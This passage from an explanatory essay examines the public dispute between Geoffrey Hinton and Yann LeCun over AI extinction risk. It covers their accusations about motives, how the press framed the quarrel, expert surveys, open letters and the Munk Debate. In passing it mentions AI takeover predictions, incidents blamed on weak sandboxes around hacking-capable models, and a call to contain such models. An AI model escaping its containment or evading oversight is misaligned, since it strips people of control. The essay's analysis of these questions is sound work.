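The coordinator sends these out and the sites repeat the process. AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* reports a first trial in which four sites trained shared models by exchanging only weights: India's BharatGen, Monash University in Australia, and sites in Sydney and Virginia. The trial shows that the method can work across continents, but it is far from training a model that could compete with the best. Keeping the data at home also doesn't fully protect privacy, because a model can memorise some of its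 training text, which then leaves the country in the weights.

Tapestry is a better answer to the concentration of power than open release alone, because it doesn't rely on one company's generosity, but it doesn't address Hinton's objection. The same objection applies to LeCun's own safety plan, since anyone who downloaded the model could set the weight on every guardrail to zero. LeCun could reply that the many people who left the guardrails in place would stop the few who didn't, an argument Hinton mocked in 2023.

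LeCun's tone had hardened by 22 November 2026, when he wrote on X that Amodei had been exaggerating the dangers ever since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal", and called this a new medieval obscurantism (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). He was responding to a video of Amodei's July 2023 testimony to the US Senate, where Amodei warned that nobody can control a model after its release. But Perrigo reports that Amodei said in July 2026 that he had never advocated a ban and would not support one. Amodei wants the government to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed.

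Hinton's demand for independent proof of safety before release would have much the same effect. According to 快科技's *AI教父辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report, he told the *Guardian* that the AI "Chernobyl" he has warned of could come this year or next, and that hackers would cause it by using AI, for example to black out a large area or paralyse the financial system for a week. Someone willing to misuse a capable model could carry out such an attack without the AI itself going rogue.

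A rule like this could allow open release of models that pass. The test would have to be stricter for open models, because examiners would need to remove the safeguards first, as a criminal would. Tapestry would pose another problem, because its partners are in several countries and any of them could publish the shared weights from the country with the loosest rules.

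## What each has said about the other's motives

Throughout the dispute, people have questioned each other's motives, as when LeCun says that Amodei exaggerates AI's dangers to get open models banned. Some accuse a person of lying, meaning that he doesn't believe his own warning. Others accuse him of bias, meaning that he believes it because of his interests or temperament. The mildest accusation is that he is sincere but useful to people with other aims.

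LeCun has come close to accusing company leaders of lying. He treats Hinton as sincere, but he has offered a psychological explanation for Hinton's warnings and says they help those companies. Hinton mainly accuses LeCun of overrating his own judgment.

### The posts of late October 2023

The autumn 2023 quarrel began on 29 October with a dig at Meta, then LeCun's employer. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk, told LeCun on X that the arguments of Hinton, Bengio and others couldn't be refuted "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun answered that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying", and accused them of trying to capture the regulators. He added that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to those lobbying for a ban on open research.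 DailyAI reproduces both posts.

In the same reply, LeCun told Tegmark that if "your fear-mongering campaigns succeed", a small number of companies would control AI. "Your" seems to refer to the scientists, because it comes straight after his sentence about Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio. The Decoder read it that way, but Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) presents the remark as an attack on the heads of AI companies. LeCun was probably accusing the executives of lobbying and his old friends of frightening people.

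In Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), Andrew Ng says that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Hinton replied on 31 October that this was a conspiracy theory, and that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, a "datapoint" that didn't fit the theory.

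Hinton's departure from Google is good evidence that he means what he says. It is weaker evidence against Ng's accusation, which was about companies rather than Hinton, because a company can exploit a fear that independent scientists honestly hold. Hinton also told the podcaster Steven Bartlett in 2025 that he had left because he was 75 and wanted to retire, and that only the exact timing had to do with speaking freely.

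LeCun replied to Hinton the same day, allowing that he might be sincere. He wrote that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to put AI research "under lock and key" and protect their business. A ruder post from the end of November, included in a collection of his posts on Hugging Face, calls AI doomers the "useful idiots" of the proprietary AI industry.

LeCun was less careful about accusing others of lying than he claimed. On 31 October he echoed Ng's accusation, posting with a smiley that "at least *one* Big Tech company", meaning Meta, was publishing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". Yet VentureBeat reports that he also wrote, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used." He thought some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong, and he accused them of bias, saying they suffered from an "unwarranted superiority complex". In a post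 from about the same time, collected on Hugging Face, he wrote that he knew "Demis, at least, is sincere". The words "at least" suggest that he was less sure of Altman and Amodei.

### Whether the warnings help the companies

Hinton would be helping closed companies in the way LeCun described only if those companies wanted strict rules and the rules hurt open models more than their own.

Several large companies showed no such wish. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Zuckerberg has dismissed talk of extinction for years. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Hinton supported. Hinton told CBS News in April 2025 that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but that law still lets developers publish their models' weights.

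LeCun could answer that companies oppose rules that bind themselves and favour rules that bind their rivals, and that the campaign he warned of hasn't succeeded yet. But a later remark of his makes the charge of self-interest harder to sustain. In October 2026 he told Forlini that warnings from Altman and Amodei that AI could kill everyone were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and bad for the whole industry. If so, the warnings hurt the companies, and would serve their interests only if regulation brought them a large gain.

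Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, made a related accusation in 2023 that doesn't depend on any law. She said that big technology companies use a "quasi-religious ideology" about extinction to promote their products, according to Business Insider. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. LeCun takes the opposite view of the marketing, and nobody seems to have measured which of them is right.

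### LeCun's explanation of Hinton's change of mind

LeCun returned to the subject on 15 May 2026 in *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, an episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, where he discussed why his views diverged from Hinton's and Bengio's. In an edited translation of the interview, which may not match his English exactly, LeCun says that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, suddenly converted Hinton, who could then declare victory, retire and lecture on the dangers. LeCun's explanation is psychological. He presents Hinton as sincere in his view but rather too ready to adopt it.

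Hinton agrees that the change was sudden, telling *MIT Technology Review* in May 2023 that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. But LeCun's account omits a reason Hinton gave. In his last years at Google, Hinton had been looking for ways to run neural networks on low-power hardware that works more like a brain, and he concluded that digital networks have an advantage no brain can match.

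The advantage comes from copying. A thousand copies of one model can each learn from different data, then average the changes to their weights so that every copy benefits from what all of them learned. With a trillion weights, each exchange passes on up to a trillion numbers. Hinton estimates that a spoken sentence carries about a hundred bits, so people share what they know far more slowly. This argument is about hardware, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on Hinton's mood when GPT-4 came out.

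Personal motives could also explain LeCun's view. Hinton may have been inclined to see GPT-4 as a triumph of neural networks because he had worked toward that since the 1970s. LeCun had a reason to resist that conclusion, since training on text had succeeded before his own work on video. Both explanations are plausible, but neither helps determine what LLMs can do.

LeCun also attributes other people's fears of AI to temperament. He said on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024 that many doomers are doomers because they don't think people are "fundamentally good", according to a transcript reposted by HackerNoon. Around the start of that year, he wrote that anyone scared of AI is really scared of other humans and probably doubts that institutions will do the right things. Hugging Face's *Yann LeCun Tweets* includes that post and his proposal for a "DeTuring Award" for people who keep trying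 to scare society away from computers. He named no candidates. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known people warning about AI, had shared the Turing Award with him.

LeCun's own low estimate of the risk depends on people refusing to deploy a dangerous machine. Trusting companies and governments less than he does is therefore a reason to give a higher estimate, not only a trait of character. His explanation also leaves out Hinton's argument from subgoals, which does not require anyone to intend harm.

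Around the end of October 2023, a social media user posted a list of psychological types for "AI alarmists" that described Hinton as "Ultra-leftist, world-class eccentric". LeCun shared the list and wrote, "I have a terrible confession to make: I giggled."

### What Hinton has said about LeCun

Hinton has said much less about LeCun's motives. In November 2023 he complained about how little weight LeCun gave other experts. He was accusing LeCun of bias, but he attributed it to LeCun's confidence in himself and did not mention money. Marcus agreed, saying LeCun didn't strike him as "a particularly great listener", but Marcus had been quarrelling with LeCun for years and is not a neutral witness.

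Hinton doesn't appear to have made the obvious point that LeCun worked for a company with a large stake in open models. He has come closest in remarks about LeCun's former boss, Mark Zuckerberg. R&D World quotes him as saying that all industries, including tobacco, would like to avoid regulation, and that "people like Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg" can't be left to decide how governments regulate AI. He compared regulation to a steering wheel and rejected the industry's comparison with brakes.

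Bengio criticised LeCun more directly that autumn for lacking evidence, telling Business Insider that LeCun "doesn't know — nobody knows" whether AI is a threat to humanity.

| Date | Statement | Kind of claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2023 | LeCun: Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are doing "massive corporate lobbying" | Bias from interest | DailyAI |
| 29 October 2023 | LeCun: Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio are "giving ammunition" to lobbyists | Sincere but useful | DailyAI |
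| 31 October 2023 | LeCun: one big company is "not lying" | Lying, implied of the others | DailyAI |
| Late October 2023 | LeCun: some leaders are "genuinely worried" but have a superiority complex | Bias from temperament | VentureBeat |
| 31 October 2023 | LeCun: Hinton and Bengio are "inadvertently helping" | Sincere but useful | Business Insider |
| November 2023 | Hinton: LeCun puts too much weight on his own opinion | Bias from temperament | Marcus |
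| Late November 2023 | LeCun: doomers are "useful idiots" | Sincere but useful | Hugging Face |
| March 2024 | LeCun: many doomers don't think people are good | Bias from temperament | HackerNoon |
| May 2026 | LeCun: GPT-4 suddenly converted Hinton | Bias from temperament | Unsupervised Learning |

### When a motive matters

A bad motive doesn't make an argument wrong. The theorem that most goals favour keeping options open would be true no matter who had proved it. If somebody showed that Hinton enjoyed the attention, or that LeCun wanted to please his investors, the argument from subgoals and the case for guardrails would be just as good.

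Motives do matter when a listener has to take someone's word. Few people can check what either man says about neural networks, and Hinton's 10 per cent is a personal judgment that nobody can check. A listener then needs to know whether the speaker would have said the same thing if the truth were different. Suppose an expert says that AI is safe. The listener's odds that it is safe should change by the factor

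P(says "safe" | AI is safe) / P(says "safe" | AI is dangerous)

An expert with nothing at stake might say "safe" 90 per cent of the time if AI is safe and 30 per cent of the time if it is dangerous. Hearing "safe" is then three times as likely if AI is safe, so a listener who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of that should raise it to 75 per cent. If the expert's employer sells AI, the two figures might be 95 and 80 per cent. The ratio is then about 1.2, and the same listener should move only to 54 per cent. The interested expert may be right and honest, but his statement is weaker evidence that AI is safe.

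Hinton accepts this reasoning. In the same *MIT Technology Review* interview, he said he had good things to say about Google, and that they would be much more credible now that he had left.

By the same logic, people deserve more trust when they say things that go against their interests. LeCun told students not to work on LLMs while Meta was spending billions on them. This suggests that Meta wasn't dictating his opinions, though it doesn't show that he was right about LLMs.

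### What each man stands to gain

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his small company for $44 million, according to Fortune (2023). He owned the company with his students Krizhevsky and Sutskever, and Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021) puts his share at 40 per cent, or nearly $18 million. He was also an early investor in Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, regards talk of extinction as a distraction from nearer problems such as misinformation. Hinton would therefore do better financially if people were relaxed about AI.

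Hinton's other interests are harder to weigh. The warnings have made him far more famous outside computer science than backpropagation did, and withdrawing them would be embarrassing. Regret may also affect him. He told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. His own explanation for the warnings, given in an interview for the University of Edinburgh, is that he wanted to make sure people understood that "there really was an existential threat".

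Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told the Associated Press she was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, as Fortune (2023) reports. She had in mind Google's 2020 removal of Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models. Google forced Mitchell out soon afterwards. Her criticism of Hinton's conduct is fair, and it weakens his "datapoint" a little, because he took little financial risk by speaking at 75, but it isn't a reason to think he was insincere.

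LeCun had a clear interest in the matter while he worked for Meta, which gave its models away and would have been hurt by limits on open release. In January 2024 he wrote that the company "has always tried to do the Right Thing". His employment there is a reason to discount that claim, whether or not he believes it.

LeCun's present interest is in AMI Labs, which he chairs and which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. According to Unsupervised Learning, he deliberately put its headquarters in Paris and took no money from Silicon Valley venture capital firms. Its product is an alternative to LLMs, so the company gains if customers and investors believe that LLMs have reached their limits, and it would lose if governments stopped the development of all more capable AI. The most convenient opinion for LeCun is therefore that LLMs are unsafe but AI in general isn't, which is roughly what he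 believes. On the podcast, he called LLMs intrinsically unsafe. But he set out his design for an alternative in 2022, more than three years before the company existed, so his opinion more likely led to the company than the reverse.

### What happened when they changed jobs

A change of employer partly tests these suspicions. If someone holds an opinion because of their job, the opinion should shift after they leave.

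LeCun's view of extinction didn't change after he left Meta around the end of 2025. The following October, iNews24 reported from Seoul that he was still calling an AI takeover science fiction. Leaving did free him to criticise Meta, though. In January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that its team had "fudged" the test results of its Llama 4 models "a little bit". He also now says that he had no technical influence on the Llama models.

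LeCun has kept his view since leaving Meta, which counts against the idea that Meta's interests produced it. How much it counts depends on what else might have kept him from changing his mind. Suppose a sceptic starts out 30 per cent sure that Meta was the cause. If LeCun had retired quietly, the sceptic might have given him only a 10 per cent chance of standing firm if Meta was the cause, and 95 per cent if it wasn't. Seeing him stand firm should then lower the sceptic's confidence from 30 per cent to about 4. But LeCun started another AI company and had years of public statements to live up to, so he might well have stood firm even if Meta was the cause. If the 10 per cent becomes 50 for that reason, the sceptic's confidence should fall only to about 18 per cent.

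Hinton's record fits the view that Google had been limiting what he said publicly. In March 2023, while still at Google, he called extinction "not inconceivable"; that October, he predicted an AI takeover. He also became more critical of Google, telling CBS News in April 2025 that he was disappointed in it for going back on a promise not to support military uses of AI.

This test is hard to interpret because two things changed at nearly the same time. In early 2023 Hinton changed his mind about how soon machines would overtake people, and in May he left Google. He might have become more outspoken because he was free to speak, because he was more frightened, or both. His March remark came several weeks before he resigned, which rules out the suspicion that he discovered the danger only once he had no salary to lose.

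Each man's job change is at most weak evidence that he would hold his opinion whoever was paying him, and it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

### A friendship, and Dario Amodei

The best-known evidence that Hinton and LeCun stayed friends is LeCun's photograph of them with Bengio, with a caption about staying "good friends". VentureBeat links the photograph to a party for Hinton's retirement from Google. But the collection on Hugging Face seems to run from newest to oldest, which would date the caption earlier than the posts of 29 to 31 October. The caption shows that the friendship had survived six months of disagreement, but not that it survived the later quarrel over fear-mongering and nuclear weapons.

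In his 2025 interview with Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton introduced the opposing view as that of "My friend Yann LeCun, who was a postdoc with me". LeCun was still calling him "Geoff" that August, when they argued about maternal instincts. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun begins his answer to a question about the past decade in AI with the earlier years when he, Hinton and Bengio were trying to revive interest in neural networks.

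LeCun talks about Amodei very differently. In 2025, while still at Meta, he wrote on the social network Threads that Amodei was "a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'", meaning human-level AI. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports two possible explanations he gave. Either Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he had a "huge superiority complex" and thought ordinary people too stupid or immoral to have such a tool.

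Amodei himself gives another explanation. He says somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for cautious developers to be among the leaders. That reasoning is convenient for a man who runs an AI company, and many people who fear AI reject it, but he could sincerely believe it.

By October 2026 LeCun was telling Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and "crazy". He said many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", and explained that he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with the risks of AI. Amodei denies belonging to it. LeCun pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two charities aligned with the movement, though her marriage is weak evidence of what Amodei believes.

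The following month, LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers. This is in tension with calling him deluded, which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings, because someone who exaggerates for effect knows that he is going too far. Amodei could believe in a danger and still overstate it, but LeCun hasn't said that this is what he means.

Hinton's warnings are at least as stark as Amodei's, so their content can't explain why LeCun treats the two men differently. Amodei sells closed models that compete with the open ones LeCun wants, and he builds the kind of system LeCun is trying to replace. Hinton does none of this, and LeCun has known him since 1985.

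## How the dispute was reported, and what disagreement among experts does to public opinion and policy

Most people know the dispute between Hinton and LeCun from news stories about the "godfathers of AI". According to Fortune (2023), the label caught on after the two men and Bengio won the Turing Award. The label shows readers that the people arguing know the subject, but it also makes three prizewinners represent a field of many thousands and draws more attention to who disagrees with whom than to why.

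### "Begs to differ"

On 15 June 2023, Fortune introduced LeCun with the line "A 'godfather of A.I.' begs to differ". It reported that the other two "godfathers" had regrets about their life's work and feared that people would misuse AI. The founders of deep learning did disagree, and that was important for readers to know, but the article contrasted this fear of misuse with LeCun's dismissal of the idea that machines would take over. Someone can dismiss a takeover and still worry about misuse. LeCun himself had named government surveillance as a danger in 2019.

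An ABC News story from July 2023, excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), presented LeCun's "preposterously ridiculous" remark as a reply, introducing it with "Other AI luminaries, however, have balked." LeCun had made the remark more than five weeks earlier, at Meta's press event in Paris. The excerpt includes the insult but omits his reason for it, that machines have not evolved a wish to dominate.

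Three reports of the same letter show how much framing can vary. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems that can hack. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) stated that LeCun "did not sign the letter" and was less alarmed because he considered the recent incidents mainly engineering failures. This one-sentence summary is fair, although Reuters still called him "Meta's Yann LeCun" about ten months after he had left the company.

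On the Russian site Lifehacker, Вильтовский wrote in *«Крёстные отцы ИИ» и 400 учёных потребовали запереть мощные нейросети в «песочницах»* that LeCun had refused to sign the letter, which implies that somebody had asked him. Reuters reported no such request. In *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, Landymore (2026) credited the letter to the "godfathers" in the headline and mentioned LeCun only as an unnamed exception in the article. The headline also said that "models" needed to be cut off from the internet, but the letter asked for this only for models capable of cyberattacks.

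Other reports sorted people into teams. AFP's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) was headlined as a guide to "who's who in the AI wars". LeCun fits neither team well, since he does not fear extinction but calls language models unsafe and a dead end. Marcus described the November 2023 quarrel as "heavyweights" fighting on X, and illustrated it with a computer-generated picture of boxers. One reader commented that it was hard to criticise Congress for regulating too much or too little when experts disagreed so widely. Another asked who needed AI to doom us "when we have jokers like this lot". Two comments are not a survey, but they are examples of the reactions that worry people who study science reporting, who fear that disagreement among experts gives politicians an excuse and may make the experts seem not worth hearing.

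### An even split, or two out of three

Researchers use the term "false balance" for news coverage that gives opposing claims equal weight regardless of the evidence or the number of experts behind them. Quoting Hinton and then LeCun suggests that the field is evenly split, while reporting that "two of the three godfathers" are worried suggests that most of the field is. Both accounts of the three men are accurate, but neither measures opinion across the field.

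A sample of three would be almost useless as a guide to researchers' opinions even if it had been drawn at random. If a share p of all researchers is worried about extinction, the chance that exactly two out of three are worried is 3p²(1 − p), which is 44 per cent if 70 per cent of the field is worried and 19 per cent if 30 per cent is. Finding two worried researchers out of three is therefore only 2.3 times as likely in a mostly worried field as in a mostly calm one. In fact, a prize committee chose Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, and they have influenced one another for forty years.

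How divided experts appear also depends on the question they are asked. In Field's (2025) survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 43 per cent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, but 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. The two figures add up to 121 per cent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Those people would not fit into a news story that divides experts into two camps.

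Reporting how many experts take each side alongside the quarrel doesn't fully solve the problem. In experiments that the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 2016, all participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less, and they were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on issues where nearly all the experts agreed.

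Surveys show that AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction, so a story with two sides distorts expert opinion less than it would on climate change, where there is a strong consensus. It misleads mainly by leaving out the researchers in between, who put the risk at a few per cent.

### Who signed the public statements

Signatures are another rough measure of opinion, and the press has often used them to show where the godfathers stand.

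| Statement | What it asked for | Hinton | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Signed | Did not sign |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Signed | Does not appear to have signed |
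| Containment letter, October 2026 | An international body to set containment standards and keep a register of incidents | Signed | Did not sign |

The 2023 statement was a single sentence and demanded no restrictions. That helps explain why the heads of all the major AI companies could sign it, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes. The day it came out, LeCun wrote on X that superhuman AI was "nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks", largely because it didn't exist yet.

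Signatories to the 2025 statement asked for much more. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported hundreds of signatories on the day of publication, and BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* soon reported more than 1,500, including politicians, religious leaders and artists. No head of an AI company signed that month. LeCun's absence is unsurprising because he opposes regulating research and development, and such a ban would cover his own attempt to build machines as intelligent as people.

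LeCun had earlier endorsed the 2017 Asilomar Principles, a list of 23 guidelines for AI. One of them says that people must plan for catastrophic or existential risks with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". Someone who thinks the expected impact is tiny can accept that principle without committing to much planning.

A missing signature is weak evidence of what a person believes. Hinton had already spoken of extinction as a possibility when the March 2023 letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but he was still working for Google and did not sign it.

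LeCun did not sign the 2026 letter, although he too blames poor sandboxes for the incidents and the letter asked for stronger ones. Reuters reports that the scientists who signed it, from 34 countries, wanted companies to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first. They also wanted independent oversight, because they thought voluntary commitments were not enough. A month earlier, six companies had made such commitments in a White House accord, with no formal means of enforcing them. LeCun may well have objected to independent oversight and not to the sandboxes, but the reports don't cover his reasons.

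### The Munk Debate

Four scientists debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Bengio and Tegmark in favour, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, against. Hinton did not debate, although it took place in his home city and people sometimes remember it as part of his quarrel with LeCun.

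Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they could change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked for votes by email. They first reported 61 per cent in favour and 39 per cent against, and later 64 and 36, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) and the comments below it. LeCun and Mitchell won under the event's rules because they had gained votes.

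The result shows very little about who had the better arguments. The organisers did not say how many people replied. If 500 did, sampling error could move the result by about four points in either direction, which is more than the change they recorded. The people who replied by email may also have differed from those who didn't.

LeCun and Mitchell were on the same side but disagreed about a good deal. In *Munk AI debate*, Steven Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's guardrails, writes that LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, though not through language models, while Mitchell thought nothing dangerous would arrive in the foreseeable future. LeCun's view on timing was therefore closer to Bengio's than to Mitchell's. Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, guessed that Mitchell's flat dismissal had made LeCun look like a reasonable moderate.

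Byrnes, who was also on Bengio and Tegmark's side, thinks the four often talked past one another. The motion didn't specify a date or a type of AI, yet all of them argued about how soon machines would match people and whether language models would be the ones to do it. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, he writes, nobody would deny that it was an existential threat. The debaters also kept moving from whether the risk existed to what governments should do about it. Byrnes points out that a person can think alcoholism is a serious problem and still not want Prohibition back.

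Numbers were also misreported. Von Wendt, a sympathetic listener who had watched the whole debate, gave 10 to 50 per cent in a summary as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio wrote in to correct this. The figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and he had got it by asking a group of researchers at a workshop to raise their hands.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

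Mitchell argued at the debate that talking about extinction was a dangerous distraction from the harm AI already does, such as bias and misinformation. Many others have said the same. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today".

Experimental evidence counts against the idea that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Overall, they were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. The catastrophic headlines made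 people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

The experiments measured what people said after reading headlines. They can't show what happens when a newspaper has to divide limited space, or a ministry a limited budget, among different AI risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also considers political attention, and concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported because attention to immediate problems has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside talk of extinction. Even so, attention to present harms might have grown faster without that talk.

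LeCun makes a different complaint, that fear of extinction is itself destructive. Hoes and Gilardi found that a few headlines were enough to raise that fear, which partly supports his complaint. Whether the extra fear does harm depends on whether the danger is real.

### What disagreement does to trust

Nobody seems to have tested how people react to the dispute between Hinton and LeCun. The nearest experiments use invented news stories about other sciences. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, tested 105 students, 110 people recruited online and 105 members of the Australian public. In the first experiment, each student read 16 articles of about 50 words in which a scientist made a claim, for instance that a species of bird flies higher on moonlit nights, and a second person called the finding debatable.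 The researchers varied whether the second person was an expert in the subject and whether they had a stake in the matter. After each article, the students rated their trust in the first scientist and their belief in the claim from 0 to 10.

In all three groups, people trusted the first scientist more when the critic came from another field. Among the students this effect was moderate, about 0.4 of a standard deviation. A critic's vested interest mattered less. It raised the students' trust in the first scientist from 6.05 to 6.32 and hardly changed the other two groups' trust.

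If the results carry over to AI, a public disagreement between Hinton and LeCun would badly damage the credibility of both, because each is plainly an expert in the other's subject. LeCun's job at Meta would have mattered less to most readers than his critics hoped. But every article in the experiment contained a disagreement, so the results show which critics do the most damage but don't measure the effect of disagreement itself. The experiment also used deliberately dull claims, and people may respond quite differently to a claim that they might die.

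Hearing the arguments at length can change the views of people new to them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended an evening at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of those with little previous knowledge, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. The self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them. But the numbers are small. The study puts the odds against chance for the newcomers at 512 to 1, which is 2⁹ and would fit nine people all changing their estimates in the same direction. The audience was also far from typical. The 89 people who answered both surveys gave a median estimate of 70 per cent afterwards, several times Hinton's figure.

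Experts' opinions seem harder to change. Field asked experts to read one of four short texts, ranging from a warning by Stuart Russell to an ordinary magazine article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions barely changed, and the strongly worded texts had little more effect than the mild one. However, only 87 people reached this part of the survey, too few to detect a small effect.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (keeping control of systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But worried people have more reason to read about safety, so the worry may have come first. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers among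 them came from a single fellowship programme. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion.

### What politicians have cited

The idea that AI could cause human extinction reached governments soon after Hinton left Google. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on that risk in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She attributed it to leading developers, academics and experts and did not name Hinton. *Big bang, low bar* records that the subject also came up in the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November.

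Senator Wiener quoted Hinton's endorsement in publicity for SB 1047, the clearest case of a legislator using Hinton's name. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and named neither Hinton nor LeCun in his veto message. Politicians have also heard from LeCun, who testified before the US Senate's intelligence committee in September 2023, when he was still at Meta.

These cases show that both men had access to politicians, but not that either changed a vote. A politician who has already decided can quote whichever of the two agrees. Regulators in Brussels seem unmoved by the latest warnings. Reuters reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said four days before the containment letter that the existing AI Act was enough to handle rogue AI systems.

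The November 2023 quarrel took place while European governments were negotiating the EU's AI Act. Cédric O, a former French minister who by then worked for the AI company Mistral, joined in on X, and Marcus says that LeCun rushed to defend him. Marcus urged readers to contact anyone they knew in an EU government. There is no evidence that the posts affected the outcome of the negotiations.

### When sceptics and worriers work together

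Posts on X encourage people to answer the weakest version of an opponent's view in front of their own supporters. Psychologists have developed a more demanding method called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on the question and work on it together. They look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds.

In April and May 2023, while Hinton was leaving Google, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried specialists to forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes the eight weeks they spent reading, forecasting and talking. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the specialists 31.

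| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10 per cent | 0.12 per cent |
| Worried specialists' median | 25 per cent | 20 per cent |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small shift in the specialists' estimates. Of the six specialists who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk after GPT-4 came out. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both also expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90 per cent and the specialists at 88.

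The specialists and the sceptics disagreed about how fast the world changes. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the specialists gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. They were closer on the chance of some kind of very bad outcome over the next thousand years, which the specialists put at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30 per cent. The sceptics were also more suspicious of theoretical arguments with many steps, and said that demonstrations would persuade them more. LeCun has much the same attitude to Hinton's argument from subgoals.

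How the participants were chosen may have widened the gap. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in the effective altruism movement recommended the specialists, and the institute chose both groups because they disagreed strongly. But Hinton and LeCun disagree about as strongly, and they have spent far less time systematically examining each other's reasons.

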